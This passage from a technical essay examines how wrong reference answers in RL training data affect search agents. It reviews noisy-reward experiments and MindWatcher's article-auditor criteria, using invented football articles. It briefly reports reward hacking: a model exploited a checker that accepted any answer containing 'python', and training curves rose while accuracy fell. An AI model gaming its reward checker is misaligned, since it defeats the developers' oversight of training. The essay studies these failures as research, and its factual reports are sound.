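A real training set mixes questions whose J is near 1 with others whose J is 0 or less. The theory treats each question separately, and the experiment applied the same error rates to every question, so neither shows what happens when one agent learns from both kinds and an update on one question changes its behaviour on all the others.

The simplest way to predict whether training will work is to average J over the questions and see whether the result is positive. If a share $f$ of them resemble the Reval question and the rest are sound, the average is $(1-f) - 0.67f$, which stays positive until 60 percent of the questions are faulty. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that partly supports this method. When the researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent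 of the maths questions, which makes the average J 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, against 75.9 percent with correct rewards. With half the questions reversed, and an average J of 0, it failed to learn. But Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed with 30 percent reversed, where the average is 0.4, so the average is a poor guide to whether training will work.

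Yang and colleagues analysed mixed sets directly. Their theorem covers cases where the model, before training, is more likely to give the right answer than the false reference answer. Updates on sound questions then also improve the answers to faulty ones, because the model uses the same weights for both. In early training this spillover outweighs the harm as long as the share of faulty questions stays below

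$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}$$

Here $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on sound and on faulty questions, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly an update on a sound question carries over to a faulty one. If $G_c$ and $G_n$ are equal, a $\gamma$ of 1 gives a threshold of 50 percent and a $\gamma$ of 0.25 gives 20 percent. The value of $\gamma$ for news questions is unknown. The theorem's starting condition may also fail for a rumour with many copies, since an agent that mostly finds the copies will favour the false answer from the start.

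Yang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base, another small open model, on 800 maths problems. They replaced a share of the reference answers either with text the model was unlikely to write (inactive) or with wrong answers it had just given (active). The table gives the model's average score on six maths tests, which was 24.8 percent before training.

| Share of wrong reference answers | Score with inactive ones | Score with active ones |
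|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

With 10 percent of the reference answers wrong, active errors lowered the score by 6.3 points more than inactive ones. From 30 to 70 percent, the two differed by less than two points, which means little with such a small training set. At 90 percent, active errors left the model worse than it was before training. The difference was clearer on three tests outside mathematics. With half the reference answers wrong, the model averaged 57.2 percent on those tests after inactive errors and 49.1 percent after active ones.

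A search agent learns habits that carry over from one question to another, such as believing the first page it finds or checking whether another page denies the claim. When all the pages on a subject agree, both habits lead to the same answer and the same reward, so training on that question favours neither. Training can favour one habit over the other only on questions where copies of a false claim circulate. The share of those questions that are faulty may therefore be a more useful measure than the share of faulty questions in the whole set.

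In an invented set of 1,000 questions, the pages agree on 930. On the other 70, copies of a false claim circulate, and the reference answer repeats that claim on 50 and is right on 20. This means 95 percent of the reference answers are right, and the average J is about 0.92. Yet on the 70 questions where believing the copies and checking them lead to different answers, believing is rewarded on 50 and checking on 20. This argument follows from how the rewards work and is not supported by an experiment. If it holds, a small share of questions with false copies could make an agent credulous while its overall accuracy keeps rising.

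### The claim that wrong reference answers do little harm

Several experiments published in 2025 suggested that models can learn almost as well from wrong reference answers as from right ones. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, only on answers that were supposed to be wrong. On MATH-500, it scored within 5 percent of the same model trained on correct answers. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked whether the answers in that training data really were wrong.

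Of 20 randomly chosen answers that had been marked wrong, 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original answer key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different notation.

Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list all valid answers to every problem. A program and a second language model compared these lists with the supposedly wrong answers. Zhu and Kang checked samples of the comparisons by hand and improved the second model's instructions whenever they found a mistake. They found no mistakes in the last sample of 100, which puts the comparison's error rate below about 3 percent. In all, they removed 16.4 percent of the dataset because the supposedly wrong answers were correct, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

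A model trained on wrong reference answers scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers, 10.0 points lower on AIME problems, and 8.5 points lower on AMC problems. AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions. The model did no better than one rewarded just for putting any answer in a box, so its remaining improvement needed no information about which answers were right.

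Zhu and Kang found that wrong reference answers lowered the average test score at every share they tested. The loss grew steadily from a modest 1.5 points with a tenth of the answers wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

The model trained on wrong answers earned 149 percent more reward during training than the one trained on right answers. The wrong answers were mistakes the same model had made earlier, so it reproduced them easily. Anyone monitoring the run would have seen a better training curve while the model got worse. Its reasoning also became shorter, averaging 932 tokens on AIME problems, compared with 1,343 after training on correct answers.

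Training on wrong answers also left the model unable to solve some problems it could solve before. Zhu and Kang gave each model several attempts at every problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. By this measure, the model trained on wrong answers scored up to 6.1 points below the untrained model.

Random reference answers did even more harm than the model's own mistakes. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. This is surprising because a model rarely matches a random number, so most such questions should be inactive. A possible reason is that GRPO gives a lone success a large weight. In the groups of 16 that Zhu and Kang used, a single lucky match gets an advantage of +3.87.

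Gains from wrong rewards can also come from what the model had already learned. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards and by 29.1 points with correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. When given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model reproduced the rest for 54.6 percent of them, which suggests it had seen many of the problems before. Researchers still disagree about how much of the gain this explains.

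### Algorithms that correct for errors

Zhu and Kang also tested five variants of GRPO that might be less affected by errors, using a training set in which half the reference answers were wrong. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation. TIS corrects for differences between the software that generates the rollouts and the software that trains on them. DAPO discards unanimous groups and loosens the upper limit on each update, while SAPO adapts that limit during training. PGFC adjusts the rewards for a known error rate, and Zhu and Kang gave it the exact rate, which a developer would not normally have.

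None of the five beat ordinary GRPO by more than two points on all the tests at once. All stayed between 3.1 and 7.3 points behind ordinary GRPO trained with correct reference answers.

The Reval group helps to explain why. Its rewards are two ones and six zeros, the same as when two rollouts solve a hard question with a sound reference answer. An algorithm that receives only the rewards cannot distinguish a wrong reference answer from a hard question. Knowing that half of all reference answers are wrong does not help, because it does not identify which ones. Discarding unanimous groups removes the inactive false answers but leaves the active ones in training.

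Corrections of this kind work on errors that follow a fixed pattern. Gupta and Joshi report that PGFC raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when its developers tested it on a program that rejected right answers because of their format. A developer can estimate how often a program makes that mistake by sending some of the rejected answers to a second checker. But if the reference answer is wrong, a second checker that uses the same reference would reject the same right answers.

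Yang and colleagues had more success with a method that changes the reference answer. For each question, their program records the answer that most rollouts give. If the same answer keeps coming first and its share is rising, the program makes it the new reference answer. With half the reference answers wrong and active, this raised the average maths score from 35.5 to 41.9 percent. A standard remedy from supervised learning, keeping only the examples with the smallest loss, cut the score to 18.1 percent. In reinforcement learning, a small loss often means only that all the rollouts for a question received the same reward.

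In the Reval group this relabelling would favour the correct answer, since five of eight rollouts answer "Harwick Town". But if five had found copies of the rumour, the majority would have confirmed the false answer. The method also needs many passes over each question, and it worked best after five passes through the training set. Training for search agents may not last that long, because each rollout is slow and expensive. Chang and colleagues trained theirs for 40 steps with 32 questions in each, at most 1,280 questions from a set of about 2,200, so the run ended before completing one pass.

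### Errors made by people

The wrong answers in the maths experiments came from a model or a random number generator. To test the effect of human errors, Zhu and Kang used Text2SQL, the task of translating a plain-language question into a database query. They took 600 random training items from BIRD, a widely used collection with many known errors. One researcher proposed a correction for each faulty item and another checked it. They corrected 372 items, or 62 percent.

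Zhu and Kang then trained five open models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original items and on the corrected ones. The models could run a query, look at the result and revise the query over several turns, which is closer to what a search agent does than solving a maths problem in one go. They were tested on a separate set of questions that others had corrected, so that errors in the test would not hide the effect. All five models scored lower after training on the original items than after training on the corrected ones, by 5.7 to 12.1 points. PGFC again brought no consistent improvement and left the models 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on the corrected items.

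This is the best evidence that natural errors matter as much as artificial ones and that they also affect larger models. It does not show what a small share of errors would do, because most of the original items were faulty. Many errors in such collections also come from ambiguous wording, so they are more like the errors caused by vague and opinion-based questions than those caused by false rumours.

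### Why the findings differ

*Rate or Fate?* predicts that training with a positive J will eventually reach the same performance as training with correct rewards, but more slowly. Zhu and Kang trained their models until they stopped improving and still found a lasting drop in performance, even when only a tenth of the reference answers were wrong. The two results are compatible because the errors in the two studies are structured differently.

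Suppose a judge makes a mistake in one verdict out of ten, at random. Every question then has a J of 0.8. A right answer that misses its reward in one rollout will usually get it in the next, so the mistakes average out. Now suppose instead that one reference answer in ten is false. J is 1 for nine tenths of the questions, but 0 or below for the rest, where the same error recurs in every rollout and more rollouts don't average it out. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two findings in the same way, by separating random flips from wrong reference answers that follow the model's own mistakes.

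The experiment by Lv and colleagues doesn't fit this distinction perfectly, since it reversed the rewards for whole questions and Qwen still learned. This may be because reversing the rewards favours every wrong answer equally, so no particular mistake gains much over the others, whereas a false reference answer rewards only one mistake.

Gupta and Joshi identify false rewards that the model can trigger at will as the most dangerous kind of error. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python", and accuracy on simple arithmetic fell from 85.6 to 0.6 percent. When the trick worked only half the time, the model did not adopt it, because solving the problems earned more reward. A single rumour can't be exploited this way, since "Port Lennox" is the answer to only one question. But believing whatever most pages repeat could become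 such a trick if it earned reward on enough questions. Unlike the word "python", it also works on sound questions, so the agent would give up little by adopting it.

The effect of wrong answers also depends on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer, so that training rewarded errors the model already tended to make. They found little loss with up to 30 percent of the answers wrong, and Qwen models tolerated up to 70 percent in mathematics and science. With half the answers wrong, Llama models did worse in mathematics, and Qwen did worse on graph puzzles, which are rare in its training text. Llama's reward during training was much the same at every error rate, a sign that it was memorising the wrong answers.

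Rahman and colleagues attribute the tolerance to what a model already knows about the subject. A question about last week's football is like the graph puzzles in that the agent has no prior knowledge of the answer to check a false one against. It does have general search skills, but whether these protect it similarly is an open question.

### Evidence from search agents

Apart from a filtering experiment on forecasting questions, nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, science problems, code and database queries. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. The survey covers work up to September 2026, and they found no study of how checking errors affect agent training.

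The closest test on a search agent comes from *S3-R1* (Goel, Udathu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions that require several simple keyword searches of a fixed collection of documents. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote extra questions from the documents and answered each one twice, once from the documents it had used to write the question and once from the top 40 search results. The researchers kept a question only if the two answers shared enough words.

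Adding the checked questions to the original training set raised the share of correct first attempts on all four test sets. On HotpotQA, where each question combines facts from several documents, the share rose from 44.1 to 48.3 percent. A model trained with unchecked questions did worse than the one trained with checked questions. Goel and colleagues attribute this to "noisy or unsolvable questions". Some of the discarded questions may have had wrong answers, while others had correct answers that the keyword search could not find. The experiment does not separate these cases, so it can't show how much of the damage came from wrong answers.

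The check also could not have caught a false source document, because Gemini took its first answer from the documents that the question came from, and the search ran over the same collection. If one of those documents had falsely reported that Reval was joining Port Lennox, both answers could have been "Port Lennox", and the question would have passed.

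## The auditor and its criteria

Checking an answer against its source document cannot reveal that the document is wrong. MindWatcher's developers use their auditor earlier, to select which news articles go to the question generator.

### From the sports portals to the question generator

The developers chose sports news before they filtered anything. *MindWatcher* explains that sports news has definite results and contains relatively little opinion or fake news. Match reports also include pictures of shirts, scoreboards and play, which suit an agent that has to combine images with text.

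The crawler visits only sports portals that the developers regard as authoritative, though they do not name them.

The auditor, which the developers call the "Data Auditor", applies a set of rules named the "Factuality Protocol" to the articles that pass the simple filter for text and pictures. There are two retention criteria:

- The article describes a completed event with a clear timeline, such as a match result or a completed transaction.
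- The text gives key information, such as who took part and what they did, that matches the pictures.

The rejection criteria cover "purely subjective content", under which the developers list rumours, predictions of future games, gossip, and vague summaries without verifiable details. "Subjective" is a loose label for this list, since a rumour that two clubs have agreed a fee is a factual claim. Many articles also combine a result with a rumour, so they are not "purely" subjective, and the criteria contain no rule for them.

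The auditor discards about 40 percent of the articles. An accurate article also fails if its pictures do not match its text, and the developers do not break the discards down by reason, so the figure does not show how much sports news is unreliable. The developers publish the instructions for the agent and the judge, but not the auditor's instructions or the name of its model, which they describe only as "strong". Other researchers therefore cannot rerun the auditor or find out how it handles mixed articles.

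The question generator receives the articles that pass. Its rules about absolute dates, pictures and mentions of the article affect only how the question is worded, so the facts stay as the article gives them.

### The criteria applied to six articles

The criteria are short enough to apply by hand. The six articles below are invented, and the decisions follow the published criteria as written. The real auditor's decisions might sometimes differ.

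> *Field heads Harwick to victory.* 9 March 2025. Harwick Town beat Dunmere 1–0 at home on Saturday. Captain Jonas Field headed the only goal in the 71st minute. (Picture: a Harwick player in the number 4 shirt heading the ball.)

The auditor should keep this report. The match is over, the date is clear, and the picture shows the goal that the text describes. The generator could ask in which minute the player in the number 4 shirt scored for Harwick Town against Dunmere on 8 March 2025.

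> *Harwick hit three past Dunmere.* 9 March 2025. Harwick Town beat Dunmere 3–1 at home on Saturday. Captain Jonas Field headed the last goal in the 71st minute. (Picture: the same.)

This report passes on the same grounds, although the score is wrong. A question about the score would have "3–1" as its reference answer.

> *Harwick will beat Calder Bay.* 14 March 2025. Calder Bay have lost their last five away games, and Harwick Town are hard to score against. Expect a home win tomorrow. (Picture: Harwick players in training.)

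The auditor should discard this article because it predicts a future game. Harwick won the next day, but nobody could have known that on 14 March. Discarding the article also loses a sound question about the five away defeats, which were already on record.

> *Dinner for two?* 2 April 2025. Tomas Reval dined with the owner of Port Lennox on Tuesday evening, according to another guest at the restaurant. (Picture: Reval leaving a restaurant.)

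This is gossip, so the auditor should discard it. The retention criteria alone would keep it, because the dinner is over, the day is clear and the picture fits. The auditor discards it only if the rejection criteria take precedence, which the developers seem to intend but do not state.

> *A season of two halves.* 26 May 2025. After a difficult autumn, Harwick Town looked a different side in the spring, and the supporters found their voice again. (Picture: supporters holding up scarves.)

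The auditor should discard this as a vague summary. It contains no score, name or number that could serve as a reference answer.

> *Harwick sign Sorge.* 1 July 2025. Harwick Town have signed goalkeeper Emil Sorge from Calder Bay for €2 million, both clubs announced today. (Picture: the empty stadium.)

This article fails because the picture shows neither the goalkeeper nor the signing. Both clubs have confirmed its facts, so a developer training a text-only agent would have good reason to keep the article.

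### What the criteria test

One of the two articles that pass has the wrong score, while a correct forecast and a confirmed transfer both fail. Separating the six properties that a claim needs to supply a good reference answer helps explain these results. A claim can have some of these properties without the others.

| Property | Meaning | A claim that lacks it | Does the auditor test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
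| Completed | The event was over when the article appeared | "Harwick will beat Calder Bay" | Yes |
| Specific | Names, numbers and dates leave only one answer | "Harwick looked a different side in the spring" | Yes |
| Verifiable | Some accessible record could confirm or refute the claim | "Marant lay awake until four" | Partly, by recognising claims of a kind that usually has a record |
| Stable over time | The answer is still right when the agent trains | "Reval has eight league goals" | Partly, because completed events change less than current ones |
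| Findable by search | The agent's search engine returns a page with the answer | A score on a page that the search engine has not indexed | No |
| True | The event happened as described | "Harwick beat Dunmere 3–1" | No |

"Verifiable" is easy to confuse with "true". An auditor can tell from the text that a match score is verifiable, because records of such scores exist. To learn whether a score of 3–1 is correct, it would have to check the record, and *MindWatcher* describes no such step.

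The developers do not address this difference when they argue for sports news. A match has one true result, but an article about it may report a different one. They write that the auditor leaves the generator working "only on solid factual ground", but the auditor's approval establishes only that the claims in the article would make good questions if they were true.

A short calculation shows what this means for the error rate. Suppose that a share $e$ of a portal's precise reports is false, and that the auditor keeps a share $k$ of all precise reports. If true and false reports look alike, $k$ is the same for both, and the share of false reports among those that the auditor keeps is

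$$\frac{ek}{ek + (1-e)k} = e$$

The auditor does not change the error rate among precise reports. A stricter auditor lowers $k$, so the developer loses articles, and the remaining scores are no more accurate.

There are exceptions, because true and false reports do not always look alike. An auditor that examines pictures could detect that a reported 3–1 win does not match a picture of a scoreboard at 1–0. It could also detect a score that contradicts another sentence in the same article. A model may have learned an old result in training, but a news pipeline deals mainly with later events.

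Discarding a correct prediction does less damage than keeping a false report. The developer would gain little by holding the Calder Bay preview until after the match to check its forecast, because a match report would by then supply the same fact.

An auditor cannot tell from the article alone whether a search will find the answer, because that also depends on the search engine. In the developers' comparison of search engines, accuracy on the same football questions in Chinese was 12.5 percent with Sogou and 55.4 percent with Quark. The auditor would need to know which search engine the agent uses and try some searches on it.

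### Annulled results, retractions and unconfirmed signings

The final of the 2025 Africa Cup of Nations shows that the result of a completed match can still change. Senegal beat Morocco 1–0 in Rabat on 18 January 2026, after the Senegalese players walked off for 14 minutes in protest at a penalty. In March an appeal board of the Confederation of African Football replaced that result with a 3–0 win for Morocco (Cyprus Mail, *Senegal stripped of title as Morocco declared African champions*, 2026). In November the Court of Arbitration for Sport unanimously restored Senegal's title (allAfrica, *Moroccan Football Federation Vows to Continue Legal Fight Over 2025 Afcon Win*, 2026). *Morocco maintains challenge to Senegal’s AFCON reinstatement* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the Moroccan federation intends to go to a Swiss court, so the dispute may continue.

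An auditor following the published criteria would keep an accurate article about the final, the forfeit or the court ruling, because each describes a completed event on a known date. But the official answer to "Who won the final?" was Senegal until March, Morocco for the next eight months, and Senegal again after 24 November. If a developer had written the question in January, with Senegal as the correct answer, and trained an agent on it in the summer, an agent that looked up the official result would have answered "Morocco" and received a reward of 0.

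Making dates absolute does not prevent this. The generator would date the match to 18 January 2026, but the official record of the match changed later. *MindWatcher* claims that absolute dates keep a question valid "indefinitely", which is true only if the question asks for a fact that later events cannot change. The question could safely ask for the score when play ended, or it could ask who the official champions were on a stated day, much as the question about Cade Cunningham's Nike contract does.

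The auditor's decision on a retracted article depends on when the crawler fetched the page. Suppose a portal reports on 12 February 2025 that Harwick Town have sold defender Luc Amsel to Calder Bay for €3 million. The next day it withdraws the article because the reporter had confused two players with the same surname. If the crawler fetched the page on 12 February, the auditor gets a dated report of a completed transfer and keeps it. If the crawler first arrives on 14 February, it finds either no article or a retraction notice, which the auditor can read.

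Fetching every page again just before training would catch some of these cases. But copies could remain on other sites, and an agent that found one could still earn the reward by repeating the withdrawn claim. Retraction also doesn't prove that a claim is false. If the portal had withdrawn the article because its reporter copied the text from a rival, the transfer might well have been real.

The auditor keeps completed transactions and discards rumours, but a signing that a journalist announces before the club does could count as either. The definition of a rumour leaves this case unclear because it depends on whether a credible source has confirmed the claim, and a reporter with a good record might be such a source.

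The Cunningham contract appears to be a case of this kind. Two of the agent's search results attribute the news to the basketball reporter Shams Charania, and the printed excerpts mention no announcement by Nike. The reference answer still gives the six-year term as fact. The question follows all the rules of the news pipeline, but the developers do not say whether they trained the agent on it. If the question came from the pipeline, the auditor kept an article that relied on one reporter and included a forecast of when the shoe would appear.

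Charania may well have been right, but "according to" reads the same whether the reporter is reliable or not. An auditor that judges a claim only by its form therefore has to accept both kinds of reporter or reject both. To tell them apart, it would need a record of how often each reporter's earlier stories proved correct.

Splitting the decision into several labels would at least show the developer where such cases fall. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026), a study of how share prices respond to news, uses a language model to label articles on five yes-or-no attributes:

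- scheduled;
- forward-looking;
- primary source;
- quantified;
- rumour.

With labels like these, the developer could collect all the articles that give figures but lack a primary source, check a sample, and decide what to do with the whole group. The developer could also see how much of the 40 percent was removed for each reason. The labels would still describe only an article's form, so the false 3–1 report would get the same labels as the true 1–0 report.

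### Why selected portals and form checks belong together

An auditor that looks nothing up can still be a sensible choice. Its criteria don't catch wrong scores, but selecting careful portals makes those less common. Careful portals still publish rumours, which the criteria remove.

A hypothetical portal publishes 80 precise reports and 20 transfer rumours, each of which yields one question. If 1 percent of the precise reports are false, they produce 0.8 false reference answers on average. If a third of the rumours are wrong, roughly the rate that Schäfer and Schäfer-Hock found for transfer articles in the German press, they produce another 6.7. Without an auditor, 7.5 percent of the reference answers are therefore false. An auditor that discards only the rumours lowers this share to 1 percent. On websites where 10 percent of the precise reports are false, the same auditor would still leave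 10 percent of the reference answers false.

The errors that remain should also do less harm in training. If a single portal misreports a 1–0 result as 3–1, the agent will usually find the correct score on another site. Its rollouts will then seldom match the false score and reinforce it, whereas a rumour repeated on many sites is easy to match.

For a fresh rumour, checking how the story is worded and sourced may even work better than a quick search. In the hours after "Reval set for Port Lennox" appears, a search is likely to return copies of the story and no denial, so a model that counted agreeing pages would accept it. An auditor that discards unconfirmed transfers can reject the story because it says "reportedly" and cites unnamed sources, however many sites have repeated it.

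This defence depends heavily on the portals, and the developers report no error rate for them. It is weaker where several portals take a story from the same news agency, because a wrong detail is then repeated as well. It also does not explain why the pipeline omits a simple check of at least the scores against the official results that leagues publish. A program could do this before any question was written, and sport is one of the few subjects in which such a check is easy.

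The defence would also need further work to apply to other kinds of news. A report on a criminal investigation or a company's finances can be precise and dated while the facts are still in dispute, and there may be no official table to settle them. An auditor with the same criteria would keep many such reports, so the developer would depend on the outlets even more than MindWatcher's developers do.

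Zhang and colleagues also restrict the sources for LiveNewsBench, which covers world news, to a list of outlets that spans different regions and political leanings. They take events from Wikipedia's archive of current events and search for articles published from three days before an event to eleven days after it. They find 5.3 articles per event on average. Their question writer must use more than one article for each question and avoid answers that may change over time.

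The longer window gives outlets some time to correct early mistakes, and a model that reads five articles may notice when two of them disagree. But the rule about using several articles is meant to make the questions harder, and it does not require two articles to confirm the same fact. One article can supply a minister's name and another the date of a resignation. If the date is wrong and no other article mentions it, the question still passes.

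### A document filter for general web pages

MindWatcher's criteria are stricter than those of pipelines that aim for volume. *Webscale-RL* (Cen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Salesforce pipeline that turned about a million documents into 1.2 million questions with short answers. Some 550,000 of the questions come from DCLM, a large collection of web text, 350,000 from Wikipedia, and the rest from collections of mathematics and code.

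Simple rules first remove documents of obviously low quality. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then reads each remaining document and decides whether it qualifies. It removes pages that consist mostly of menus, headers and footers, along with fragments that lack the context needed to check an answer. Unlike MindWatcher's developers, Cen and colleagues publish the filter's instructions, which contain three criteria:

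- The material is informative and self-contained.
- It is possible to extract a question and its answer from it.
- The content has sufficient depth and clarity.

None of these criteria concerns rumours, predictions or whether an event is over. Of the six Harwick articles, the filter would certainly have grounds to reject "A season of two halves", and perhaps "Dinner for two?" for its lack of depth. The preview of the Calder Bay match could pass because of the five away defeats, and the Sorge transfer because the filter requires no picture. The January rumour about Reval could pass because it names a club, a fee and a contract length, which all make convenient short answers.

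Cen and colleagues call their questions "verifiable" in a different sense. They mean that the reference answer is short and clear enough for a language model to compare with the trained model's answer. "Port Lennox" is verifiable in this sense whether or not Reval ever signed. A later step in the pipeline checks each answer, but only against the source document.

The pipeline also has no rule about dates. One of its printed questions is what is notable about how customers of Alterna Bank, a mainly online Canadian bank, can access their accounts, compared with most other direct banks. The reference answer is that some accounts can be accessed through branches. That answer would become wrong if the bank stopped offering the service, and the question doesn't specify a year. MindWatcher's published rule might not have helped, because it covers relative expressions such as "this season", which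 this question doesn't contain.

Some of these omissions matter less for this pipeline. The model in training answers without searching the web, so it makes no difference whether a search engine can find the source document. Encyclopedia articles and mathematics also contain fewer fresh rumours than a news feed. But false claims that are common on the web are still a risk, because a model may repeat from memory a claim that appeared many times in its earlier training text.

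More recent work ties questions more closely to their documents but adds no test of truth. *The WoW* (Sun, Duan and colleagues, 2026) turns educational documents into exercises for supervised training. Each exercise must be supported by its document, make sense without it, and require reasoning. Of about 309,000 documents processed, only about 100,500 contributed an exercise that survived selection. To be selected, an exercise must combine separate pieces of information and build later steps on earlier ones, then score highly for depth of reasoning, synthesis and importance. An exercise based on a false premise could do well on all of these criteria.

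Nearly 120,000 of the 188,700 exercises come from articles on CSDN, a Chinese online community for programmers, so the accuracy of many reference answers depends on what its members wrote. But Sun and colleagues record the source document for every exercise, so a developer who later learns that an article was wrong can find and delete the exercises made from it.

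## How the auditor goes wrong

The auditor can make two kinds of mistake. In a false acceptance, it keeps a source document that yields a wrong or ungradable reference answer. In a false rejection, it discards a document that would have yielded a sound question. It can make both mistakes even when it follows its criteria exactly, as when it keeps the false report of Harwick Town's 3–1 win and discards the Calder Bay preview.

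### Why a rejection rate does not measure accuracy

The only figure *MindWatcher* gives for its auditor is the share of articles it discards, 40 percent. The paper doesn't report error rates, and auditors with very different error rates could discard the same share.

Auditor A works on a poor feed, where 37.5 percent of the articles are bad, meaning that they would yield wrong or ungradable answers. It catches 90 percent of the bad articles and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the good ones. Auditor B has a better feed, with 20 percent bad articles, but it catches only 80 percent of them and rejects 30 percent of the good ones. With 800 articles each, the results are:

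| | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad articles in the feed | 300 | 160 |
| Good articles in the feed | 500 | 640 |
| Bad articles discarded | 270 | 128 |
| Good articles discarded | 50 | 192 |
| All articles discarded | 320 (40%) | 320 (40%) |
| Bad articles among the 480 kept | 30 (6.3%) | 32 (6.7%) |
| Good articles among the 320 discarded | 50 (16%) | 192 (60%) |

Even a developer who checked the kept articles by hand would hardly notice a difference between A and B. The difference shows up only in the discarded articles, since most of A's were bad and most of B's were good. An auditor that discarded 40 percent of A's feed at random would also have the same rejection rate, but 37.5 percent of the articles it kept would be bad.

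If $b$ is the share of bad articles in the feed, $c$ the share of those that the auditor catches, and $w$ the share of good articles that it wrongly rejects, the rejection rate is

$$r = bc + (1-b)w$$

One known number cannot determine three unknown ones. The same problem arises when a language model grades answers and a developer reports the share that it marks correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, solve it by having people label a sample, which gives estimates of the two error rates. For an auditor, the share of good articles in the feed would then be

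$$1-b = \frac{(1-r) + c - 1}{c - w}$$

With $r$ = 0.4, this gives 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 percent, for A and 0.4/0.5, or 80 percent, for B. The sample must include discarded articles, because the kept ones alone are not enough to determine $c$ or $w$.

A poor auditor also makes the share of good articles harder to estimate precisely. If people check 100 good and 100 bad articles, and the feed is very large, the 95 percent margin of error on that share is about 5 percentage points for A and 15 for B. The sample's mix of good and bad articles can differ from the feed's, as long as the auditor makes mistakes at the same rates in both. Those rates might differ if the sample consisted of match reports and the feed was full of transfer news. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that such a mismatch distorts the result more when $c - w$ is small. The people who check the sample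 also have to find out whether each article is true, which takes longer than judging whether it reads like a proper report.

### Detecting opinion, clickbait and rumour

Without error rates for MindWatcher's auditor, the nearest evidence comes from tests of how well models recognise the kinds of text it should discard. For opinion, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and colleagues (2025), in *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025*, asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label sentences from English news articles as subjective or objective. They tried several sets of instructions. Their scores fit a test set of 122 subjective and 362 objective sentences, which gives approximately these rates:

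| Instructions | Subjective sentences caught | Objective sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Short and generic | 67% | 48% |
| Detailed, based on the annotators' guidelines | 56% | 22% |
| Detailed, with six labelled examples | 60% | 9% |

Better instructions mainly prevented false alarms and did not help the model find more of the subjective sentences. Even a vote among five models, the best combination tried, missed 41 percent of them. Some of these misses are debatable, because the people who label such sentences often disagree with each other. Larger current models may do better.

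An auditor has to turn such sentence-level judgements into one decision about an article. At a false-alarm rate of 9 percent, an entirely objective report of 20 sentences would have about two sentences flagged on average. If false alarms were independent, 85 percent of such reports would have at least one. An auditor that discarded every article with a flagged sentence would therefore lose most of the sound ones. MindWatcher's criteria avoid this by rejecting only "purely" subjective content, but the auditor then has to decide how much opinion an acceptable article can contain.

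Models seem worse still at recognising clickbait. In *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution*, Nofar, Portal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite real headlines as clickbait, then asked models to pick out the rewritten ones. Without examples to learn from, GPT-4o found only 55 percent of the clickbait it had written, and 69 percent of the headlines it flagged were not clickbait. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better. BERT, a much smaller and older model that the researchers had trained on such headlines, found 93 percent of the clickbait, and only 11 percent of the headlines it flagged were not clickbait.

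This gap is probably smaller than it looks. The published scores fit together only if about half of BERT's test headlines were clickbait, but no more than about a sixth of those given to the language models. The rarer clickbait is, the larger the share of alarms that are false. With the language models' mix of headlines, roughly four in ten of BERT's alarms would have been false. BERT had also been trained on headlines written by GPT-4o, so it may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. But *What Makes You CLIC* (2025) reports the same ranking on Croatian headlines, where all the language models it tested, including GPT-4.1, did worse than a small model trained for the task.

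The auditor has an advantage over the models in Nofar and colleagues' test because it also reads the article, while they saw only headlines. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) found that four Chinese models rated the same events as more severe when the headlines were rewritten in more emotional language. Giving the models the article as well reduced this effect by 54 to 80 percent. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that labels news previews as misleading or not, and its labels agreed with human annotators more than 94 percent of the time. An auditor may therefore be better at catching headlines that the article does not support than at catching clickbait in general. That would help, because unsupported headlines are the ones that lead to wrong reference answers.

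The published tests on rumours are less like the auditor's task. *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction* (2026) reports accuracy above 85 percent for most of the news events in PHEME, a collection of Twitter rumours. However, the language model only assisted another model, which made the decision from the links between posts, whereas an auditor has a single article and no replies to it. *LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent* (2025) is closer because it includes tests of language models that saw only the first post about a story. These models often matched or beat older methods of early detection, but social media posts differ from articles on a sports portal.

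A transfer rumour is harder to recognise when another site copies the story and drops words like "reportedly". The auditor would discard an article that says "Reval has reportedly agreed a four-year contract" and keep a copy that says "Reval has agreed a four-year contract", which reads like a report of a completed deal, even though the discarded article may be the more honest one.

### How wording changes the verdicts

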